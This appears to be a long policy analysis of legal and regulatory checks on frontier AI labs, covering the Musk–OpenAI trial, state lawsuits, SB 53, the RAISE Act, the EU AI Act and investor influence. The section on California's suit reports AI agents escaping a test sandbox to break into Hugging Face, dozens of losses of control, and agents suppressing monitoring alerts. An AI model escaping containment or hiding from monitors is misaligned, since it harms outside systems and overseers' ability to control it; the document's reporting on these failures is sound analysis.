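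Both sides had an awkward case to make about timing. OpenAI and Microsoft had to argue that Musk had known for years about a wrong they said never happened. Musk had to explain why the 2019 and 2021 deals had not alarmed him. The more convincingly his lawyers showed that OpenAI had emptied its nonprofit in 2019, the harder it was to justify waiting until 2024 to sue.

This is a serious problem for anyone challenging a mission that erodes over several years. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit was still in control and that profits were capped. By the time the change was obvious, the deadline for suing over the early steps had passed. Deadlines suit a single broken promise better than gradual change. They do protect defendants from having to answer for old conversations after memories have faded, and OpenAI's investors had relied on its structure for years.

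After the verdict, Musk complained that the court had ruled on a "calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision substantive, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Savitt has a point, because the jury rejected Musk's account of what he knew and when. But he also said the jury had found both that Musk held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor and that OpenAI is a mission-driven nonprofit. The jury found neither, because it decided only when Musk knew enough to sue.

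The finding also applies only to Musk. It does not settle when the deadline would expire for another plaintiff, and an attorney general suing to enforce OpenAI's mission would not have to account for Musk's tweets.

### The appeal and the second phase

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because when Musk should have known was a question of fact. She said substantial evidence supported the finding, and appeals courts rarely overturn such findings.

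A more promising appeal would argue that the jury applied the wrong legal test. The law professors Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, expect the appeals court to rule on a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably get a new trial rather than a ruling on the mission, because no jury has yet considered it.

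*Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that on 26 May Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case, on his antitrust claims. That phase would also cover OpenAI's claims against Musk. *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (Daily Journal, 2025) reports that Gonzalez Rogers allowed OpenAI to pursue its accusation that Musk used misleading media attacks and a fake takeover offer to disrupt its fundraising. Neither set of claims concerns the charity's purpose.

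### What the lawsuit made public

Musk won no money for the charity and no changes at OpenAI. But his suit forced both companies to produce documents and their executives to testify under oath, which no critic of the restructuring had managed before.

Some of the records concern personal wealth. In 2017, Brockman asked himself in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He later testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would therefore cost him around $300 million.

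Others show OpenAI doing business with companies in which its own leaders have an interest. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists three:

| Company | Business with OpenAI | OpenAI insider with an interest |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, a chip maker | A $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the California agreement | Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares |
| Helion Energy, a fusion company | Talks about buying electricity | Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion |
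| Sierra, an AI company | One of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners" | Bret Taylor, its chief executive, chairs OpenAI's board |

Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI. The *Report Card* credits the trial with revealing these interests. That partly exaggerates the trial's role, because the report's source for the Helion talks is a news story from March 2026, before the trial began.

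The *Report Card* also calls these relationships "self-dealing", a stronger claim than the stakes alone can support. Cerebras may have offered the best chips for the price. California's law on nonprofits exempts such transactions if they meet certain conditions, and no court has examined how OpenAI approved these. The important questions are whether the interested directors stayed out of the decision and whether anyone independent compared the terms with a competitor's. The existing checks are unlikely to prompt these questions, since a supplier contract doesn't need the Foundation's approval or require notice to California's attorney general.

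The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation in May 2026, during the trial. Ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets, to scrutinize Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares. The commission can demand far more detail about these dealings than Musk could, and investors will want to see that detail before they buy.

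Court records show that Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft in February 2022, and that one of its aims was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". OpenAI did not publicly propose this until December 2024. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered in a 2018 email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. Gonzalez Rogers thought the email and other documents were enough for a jury to consider whether Microsoft knew of a breach. Microsoft's lawyer told The American Lawyer that nobody had ever told the company of conditions on Musk's donations, and that its own extensive checks found none.

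Testimony from an OpenAI representative helps to show how much the nonprofit gave up in 2025. The representative said that the profit cap on the 2019 company was "north of $250 billion", and that investors' returns had to reach it before the nonprofit received a share of what was left. If the cap had stayed at $250 billion, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth more than its new 26% stake once OpenAI's owners had received about $340 billion in total. That is well below the company's valuation at the recapitalization.

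But the cap almost certainly rose above $250 billion. Microsoft's 2019 investment entitled it to as much as 20 times its money. Its $10 billion investment in 2023 was capped at six times, or $60 billion, but that limit was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. If the increases compounded and Microsoft took nothing out, the limit would exceed $370 billion after ten increases. Musk's lawyers called the cap "illusory", and a cap that grows that quickly gives the nonprofit little assurance of ever being paid. Its growth also suggests that the nonprofit gave up less in 2025 than the original $250 billion figure implies.

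OpenAI responds to the broader charge of enrichment by saying that the charity has become enormously rich as well. In January it called the Foundation one of the "best resourced nonprofits ever", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. That is a good answer to the claim that Altman and Brockman looted a charity and left it with nothing, but it does not address whether OpenAI's executives should own shares in its suppliers.

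### Can a competitor protect the mission?

OpenAI argued throughout that Musk was suing to hurt a rival. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) described a campaign to build a competitor that would take the lead "not for humanity but for Elon Musk". Plenty of evidence supports this view. During the 2017 discussions, Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow". He started xAI in 2023, and it dropped its public benefit status three months before he filed this suit. One injunction he requested, which the judge also refused, would have stopped OpenAI from discouraging its investors from funding xAI.

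Musk's demands at trial are harder to dismiss as self-interest, because the $150 billion he sought would have gone to the nonprofit. But he also sought to remove OpenAI's leaders and dismantle its business, which would have helped his company xAI whether or not it helped the public.

A commercial rival can also drop or settle a case for reasons unrelated to the charity. Musk and OpenAI could have agreed on a payment or a business deal at any point, and the people OpenAI is meant to benefit would have had no say.

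Hardly anyone other than Musk could have brought the case. He needed to have made a large gift that arguably came with conditions, and then had to pay for nearly two years of litigation against some of the country's best law firms. Expert witnesses at the trial charged between $1,375 and $5,000 an hour. Anyone rich enough to do this and close enough to an AI company to have standing is quite likely to have a commercial interest in the outcome. Judge Gonzalez Rogers seems to have accepted that a plaintiff with mixed motives can raise a question that matters to the public, since she offered an early trial on the charity claim while putting the rest on hold.

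OpenAI argued that Musk came to court with "unclean hands", a defence based on a plaintiff's own misconduct, because he had tried to hire its staff for a competing business. The jury did not reach that defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, so Musk's motives did not formally decide the case. His rivalry with OpenAI still made the case harder to win, because it gave the company a simple explanation for why he had waited until 2024 to sue.

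On balance, the reply justifies letting a competitor sue, but not relying on one to protect the mission. Musk was an effective investigator because he had the money and determination to keep demanding documents. But he acted only after he had a company of his own to promote, which was too late and made him a poor guardian of the mission. A relator without a commercial stake would be better placed, if an attorney general were willing to authorise one and somebody else paid the lawyers.

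Future donors can better protect themselves by attaching clear conditions to their gifts. The donor who sued over the surgery professorship had done this, and its terms required the university to transfer the money to another medical school if it did not meet the conditions. A similar agreement in 2015, requiring OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and naming someone to enforce that condition, would have taken Musk little effort, and he would not have had to prove a trust from a handful of friendly emails.

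## Regulators and state prosecutors acting on conduct

A regulator enforcing general law does not have to address a company's mission. A company that misleads its customers or endangers the public breaks the law even if its directors believe they are serving humanity. Elon Musk, by contrast, had to show that he had sued in time and that his gifts created a trust before a jury would consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

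These laws cover every frontier lab, whatever its legal form. Google DeepMind has no legally enforceable mission, but Alphabet still has to obey consumer-protection law. But a company can betray its mission without breaking a rule. If OpenAI released the hospital model on schedule, described it honestly and followed its own published procedures, a regulator might have no case until an attack hurt somebody.

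### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face shut the intrusion down days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under two kinds of law that long predate AI.

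One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure "sandboxes". The California Department of Justice calls those assurances misleading. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the break-in, ignored or missed signs that its agents had already got out. The state doesn't have to prove that a customer believed the assurances and lost money.

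The other is public nuisance, the law against conditions that harm or endanger a whole community, such as a polluted river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, so a lab that had never made any statement about safety could still face it.

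California courts have interpreted nuisance law broadly enough to cover a danger spread across a huge number of homes, though the case took 19 years. In *People v. ConAgra*, which Santa Clara County started in 2000, an appeals court held in 2017 that three companies had helped create a nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

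Lead paint was also still on the walls, whereas OpenAI can say it has fixed its testing environment, so Bonta needs evidence that the danger continues. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without details, since a loss of control might mean that an agent opened a forbidden web page or that it took over a server. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

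Much of the case will probably depend on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in, which Bonta calls "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It had a sensible reason, because a test with the filters on would mostly measure the filters. OpenAI may find it harder to explain why the sandbox wasn't strong enough to hold models without them. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED that one focus of the job had been what happens when models can cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. That helps the state, although knowing about the general problem doesn't mean OpenAI knew this particular sandbox had a hole.

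### What the state wants from the court

Bonta is asking for an injunction, civil penalties and abatement (an order to remove the nuisance). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges.

The penalties could be trivial or enormous, because the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation and courts have wide discretion over what counts as a violation. If a judge counted only 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, or about two minutes of OpenAI's sales at $50 billion a year. If a judge instead counted every California customer who received a misleading assurance, and there were a million of them (an invented figure), the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

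The injunction matters more for safety. A court could order OpenAI to let an outside monitor inspect its test environments, for example, or to cut off internet access during certain tests. But the judge would have to make the order specific enough to enforce, even though the technology may look quite different within a year.

The law also lets a court stop someone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so an attorney general who heard about the hospital model could in theory seek an order before its release. He would need more evidence than a tester's suspicion, and within a week. In the Hugging Face case, almost four months passed between OpenAI's announcement of the break-in on 21 July and the lawsuit. That is quick for a complex case but too slow to stop a release a week away.

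### The dispute over information

California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", the company's own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If this is accurate, the subpoenas had produced little information that wasn't already public.

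OpenAI may have had decent reasons for withholding some material. A detailed account of how its agents broke into other systems could help criminals, and companies often argue with investigators over legal privilege and trade secrets. OpenAI did disclose the 80 incidents, but those reasons don't easily explain a refusal to give the attorney general detailed information on all the incidents it knew about. Having sued, the state can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its staff testify.

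OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. He said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, but it is a weak defence because a problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee. The claim of transparency is also partly right, since OpenAI has published a good deal about its failures. Bonta is using some of that material against the company, including a research report concluding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

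This gives other labs a reason to publish less, since their lawyers could conclude from the California suit that silence is safer. KQED notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, though others may have had them too. Disclosure should probably be compulsory for everyone, so that a candid company doesn't take on more legal risk than a secretive one.

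### Why California did not use its agreement

When Bonta accepted the recapitalization in October 2025, OpenAI had signed a promise to put its mission first on safety questions. Thirteen months later, he accused the company of having a culture that put growth ahead of safety, but the suit's caption cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes.

The agreement's terms partly explain this. Most of them concern governance, and the closest thing to a general rule of conduct is a promise to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". OpenAI could cite almost any safety measure as keeping that promise.

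The agreement also has no penalty clause. If OpenAI broke it, Bonta could ask San Francisco Superior Court to order compliance, or argue that his consent to the recapitalization was no longer valid, though reopening a corporate transaction would be poorly suited to fixing a technical failure such as a badly built sandbox.

The state would also find it harder to prove a breach of the mission-only rule than to prove that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring. To prove a breach, it would need to know what OpenAI's directors considered when they made a safety decision, whereas it can show that the company misled the public by comparing what it said with what it did.

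Bonta gives up very little by suing under general law first, because he expressly reserved all his rights when he signed the agreement. Documents from this suit could show what the Foundation's safety committee knew about the test environment and whether it had asked for changes. If they show that managers withheld this information from the committee, Bonta could bring a claim under the agreement in the same court.

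It also helps that he named the Foundation as a defendant, because an injunction against it would bind the body with the power to halt releases. Penalties are more awkward, because the Foundation would be paying the state with money meant for charity.

Still, the break-in was OpenAI's most serious known safety failure in the year after it signed the agreement, and the state found two general statutes more useful than the promises it had negotiated specifically with the company.

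### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

California and Delaware had a special role in 2025 because they supervise charities. Any state can enforce its own consumer-protection law, and during 2026 many of them turned to OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June | Florida | Sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT's risks to users, including children |
| 12 June | New York, as part of a 42-state investigation | Served a subpoena |
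| Early August | 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's | Told OpenAI to preserve records of the break-in |
| 24 August | Alabama | Announced a subpoena over the break-in |
| 14 October | A group of attorneys general | Sued over the safety of ChatGPT |
| 14 October | Federal Trade Commission | Demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | California | Sued over the break-in |

The 42-state investigation became public days after OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. New York demanded records on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, deep-learning models and internal policies, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. The timing of the investigation gives the states some leverage, because a company selling shares must disclose serious legal risks to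 buyers.

Most of this work concerns harm to people who use ChatGPT. By mid-November at least eight states had sued over allegations that it hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice or encourages people to harm themselves. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. The hospital case would be similar if a manager hid the testers' doubt. But a state looking mainly for evidence about teenagers and chatbots could easily miss a memo about hospital networks.

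State attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter within two weeks of its announcement, telling it to preserve everything relating "in any way" to the intrusion, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. The step was modest but useful, because a company that deletes relevant messages after such a letter risks serious penalties in court.

Expertise varies between the states. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, when the problem was that the agents had escaped from a test. An office that confuses a release with an escape will struggle to ask the right questions about how a lab contains its models.

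The number of states involved makes them harder to bargain with. OpenAI's leaders reportedly discussed leaving California in 2025, but leaving 42 states would be impractical. Republican attorneys general in Alabama, Florida and Iowa and Democratic ones in California and New York have all pursued OpenAI, so it can't expect either party's election victory to end the investigations.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic are each more than 50 pages long and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to compel leading executives to testify, according to a person familiar with the investigation cited in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). Most of the state cases concern only OpenAI, whereas the FTC investigation also covers Anthropic.

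The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It usually seeks an order or settlement that forbids the conduct, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid nothing when it settled privacy charges with the FTC in 2012, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating that settlement. A first FTC case against an AI lab would probably follow the same pattern. It would mainly turn the lab's safety promises into binding terms, with large financial penalties possible if the lab broke them.

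### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Consumer-protection law mostly holds companies to the claims they choose to make. Some legislators wanted AI developers to have duties that don't depend on those claims, starting with a duty to tell the state what they are doing.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Employees can sue a developer that punishes them for raising concerns, according to the law firm Steptoe.

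SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, according to KQED. Most of the law's incident categories apply only if someone is killed or injured, or if a catastrophe occurs. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, but one could argue that it was not designed to elicit deception of the company's monitors, so the exclusion might not apply. A reporting law is of limited use if its coverage of the year's best-known AI incident is open to months of legal argument.

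Legislators created this gap knowingly, and perhaps on purpose. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes that narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told KQED that he had worked with the governor to produce something meaningful that the governor would sign. The governor had vetoed Wiener's stronger bill a year earlier, so without a weak reporting rule there may have been no rule at all.

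The public can't read the incident reports that companies file under SB 53, because they are exempt from California's public-records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Secrecy makes sense when a report describes an unfixed security hole, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing how often companies report. There seem to have been no public enforcement actions under SB 53 yet.

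The most promising part of SB 53 may be the rule that a large developer must follow its own framework. Morrison Foerster (2025) lists failure to do so among the violations that carry a penalty. If OpenAI promised in its framework to resolve serious doubts about cyberattacks before a release, and managers released the hospital model with those doubts unresolved, Bonta could sue without waiting for an attack. The weakness is that the company writes the framework. It can avoid violations by committing to very little, and each enforcement case will encourage lawyers to make the next version vaguer.

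After the break-in, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The request may be sincere, but the changes would also impose the same costs on OpenAI's competitors.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives large developers less time to report a safety incident: 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

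The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went much further. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule would have applied directly to the decision in the hospital case if the danger was great enough. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53 and removed the prohibition.

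### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator power over the model itself. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, restrict its sale in the EU or order its withdrawal.

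Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. Under the code, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models.

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

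Some lawyers think these cases may fail because the Act exempts research. The exemption covers the testing and development of a model before a company puts it on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI never meant to test its agents on Hugging Face, so it could argue that the episode was laboratory research that went wrong. The Commission could reply that an attack on another company's live systems took place in real-world conditions. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for that model.

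| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
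| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can the regulator itself halt a release? | No | No | Yes, within the EU |
| First uses | No public enforcement case | None yet | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic; formal investigations planned |

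In the hospital case, the Commission is the only one of these regulators that could order the company to hold the model back. To do so, it would have to learn of the doubt during the week before release. Its order would protect customers and slow sales only in Europe, so an attacker could still use the model from another country to break into a hospital in Lyon.

### Whether the fines are big enough to matter

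Anthropic's $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 comes to about $5.1 million an hour. At that rate, the maximum penalties look like this:

| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 12 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 36 minutes |
| SB 53's earlier maximum | $10 million | 2 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of the nine months' revenue | about $1 billion | 8 days |

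The EU figure is only a guide, because the Act uses turnover for the whole previous financial year. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, that turnover could be much lower than its current annualized sales.

A company that cared only about money would release the hospital model rather than lose $2.5 billion in sales, even if California were certain to fine it $1 million. It might also release the model despite the largest EU fine, which would be $1.5 billion (3% of $50 billion). An order to take the model off the European market would affect the company's decision more than the fine would.

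This arithmetic leaves out several consequences of a violation. Penalties under SB 53 apply per violation, so a company that broke the law repeatedly could face many of them. A public finding that a lab ignored its own safety rules might also drive away hospitals and banks as customers, and would help private plaintiffs sue for much larger sums. Executives also dislike testifying under oath. A small fine can be enough to make a company comply with a transparency law if publishing the documents is easy and an enforcement case would embarrass it.

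But a reporting law works that way only when the company has no strong reason to hide something. In the hospital case, the company has $2.5 billion at stake, and SB 53's penalty is too small to deter it. Cutting the penalty from $10 million made less difference than it seems, because $10 million is only two hours of revenue and would not have been much of a deterrent either.

### The White House accord

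The federal government has instead asked AI companies to make promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) According to Reuters (2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

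The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to know the standards they must meet. That might be harmless if the auditors spend January learning how each company works, but it would be worse if each company settled the scope of its audit first and then pressed for standards to match.

Most checks fail in the hospital case because nobody outside the company knows about the testers' doubt. Outside auditors with access to test results and a right to speak to staff might discover it in time. Much depends on whether the auditors can report to the government over management's objections, and on who can dismiss them.

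The accord is voluntary, so no agency can fine a company merely for leaving it. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, also announced what Curi describes as an industry-wide mandate to notify it of incidents immediately and fix them, but it can't create a legal duty by announcing one. The FTC, however, could use existing law against a company that advertises outside audits and then doesn't carry them out, because the company may be deceiving its customers. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the task force.

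Companies also have reasons to keep an administration happy when it buys their products and controls exports of the chips they use. This gives them more incentive to comply with the accord than its text alone does, but it makes enforcement depend on what the administration wants at the time.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

The government can act against an AI company that seeks limits on how its model is used, as it did with Anthropic earlier in 2026. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

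Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

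The government reasonably argues that elected leaders, not Anthropic's board, should control the armed forces. A general who depends on a model also needs to know that its maker won't change it during a war. But the Pentagon could have addressed both concerns by buying from another company. Calling Anthropic a supply chain risk goes further, because it can push military contractors to drop Claude as well.

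Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, less than two days of its 2026 sales. The loss of business from contractors is harder to estimate and could be much larger. Anthropic's refusal, like OpenAI's shelving of Astra, is evidence against Lévesque's claim that financial interest always wins. However, the refusal may also have helped Anthropic's reputation with other customers and with the researchers it wants to hire.

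The appeals court's reasoning matters beyond weapons. Every safety measure a lab can take after supplying a model, such as tightening its filters or withdrawing it, requires some continued ability to influence the model. If the government can treat that ability as a security risk, a lab with military customers has a new reason to give it up.

This dispute shows the risk of relying on a powerful regulator to protect the public. In September, the administration asked AI companies to hire safety auditors while defending in court its right to penalise one of those companies for setting limits. Regulators answer to politicians, who may, like investors, want an AI company to move faster or have fewer restrictions.

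### Federal efforts to override state laws

The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta wrote to congressional leaders several times to oppose it, and it failed in July, according to his office.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the strategy depends on persuading judges or making state legislators worry about losing the money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many state rules.

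Congress does not appear to have passed an override of state AI laws by early December 2026, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January. Supporters of an override argue that 50 sets of rules would burden companies and that AI development is a national matter. The burden argument is weaker for frontier labs than for small firms, because New York's law largely copies California's and both exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from their main duties. The national argument is more persuasive, since an escaped AI agent would not be confined to one state. But it supports a federal safety law, and an override without one would replace the state rules with mostly voluntary promises.

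Congress is less likely to override general state laws than AI-specific ones. The failed 2025 ban exempted laws that treat AI like anything else, and the White House's 2026 proposal would let states keep enforcing their ordinary laws against fraud and consumer harm. This is another advantage of the way Bonta framed his suit. But the suit is still at some risk, because the White House also wants to bar states from regulating AI development. An injunction on how OpenAI tests its unreleased models would look a lot like such regulation, and OpenAI's lawyers will certainly argue this if Congress passes the proposal before the case ends.

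## Private investors and commercial partners

Investors can constrain a lab even if it hasn't broken a law. For most of their history the frontier labs have spent more than they earned, so whoever supplied the money and computing power could set terms in advance and stop paying if the lab didn't meet them. These contracts were especially important at OpenAI because its investors had no votes for years.

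### Influence without votes

The backers of OpenAI's capped-profit company had no say in management decisions, as Fortune (2025) notes. Microsoft was by far the largest of them and never had a director on the nonprofit's board. (It took a non-voting observer's seat after the events of November 2023 and gave it up the following July.)

Microsoft's influence came from its contracts, which exhibits from Musk's lawsuit describe in unusual detail. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of these documents and cautions that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. A fuller set might make Microsoft look less dominant.

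The strongest term of Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was the right to approve "Major Decisions". According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, these included changes to the company's structure, payments to its partners, and a merger or dissolution, and they needed the agreement of investors who had contributed most of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block them on its own.

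Paying in stages gave Microsoft another kind of influence. In 2022 OpenAI's most-cited internal goal was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, needed to see that figure to justify their next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales effort. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, later got a similar arrangement. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reports that Thrive had an option to invest another $1 billion if OpenAI reached an undisclosed revenue goal.

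Microsoft also obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's account of Nadella's testimony. That provides much better access to the company than California's quarterly meetings do. In the hospital case, a Microsoft engineer working near the testers might hear about their doubt before OpenAI's directors did.

Finally, a rich partner can threaten to hire the lab's staff. Microsoft did this over a single weekend.

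### November 2023, day by day

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members: Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman.

Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever had written a report for the other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The directors also had reason to feel badly informed, since Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch a year earlier from screenshots on social media.

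On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Murati, then the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive.

At noon in California on Friday, the board told Altman he was fired. Murati had called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes earlier. OpenAI immediately published a statement saying Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, quit within hours.

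By 8:25 on Saturday evening, about 32 hours after the dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. It could file the papers on Monday morning and then "support Sam in whatever way is needed", as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, put it. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees.

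On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. According to SemiAnalysis, Shear had publicly said he wanted to slow AI progress significantly. Around midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

Before seven on Monday morning, OpenAI staff were threatening to quit unless the board resigned, and Sutskever had signed their letter, according to time-stamped headlines on The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of the 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. In the letter, they threatened to move to Microsoft.

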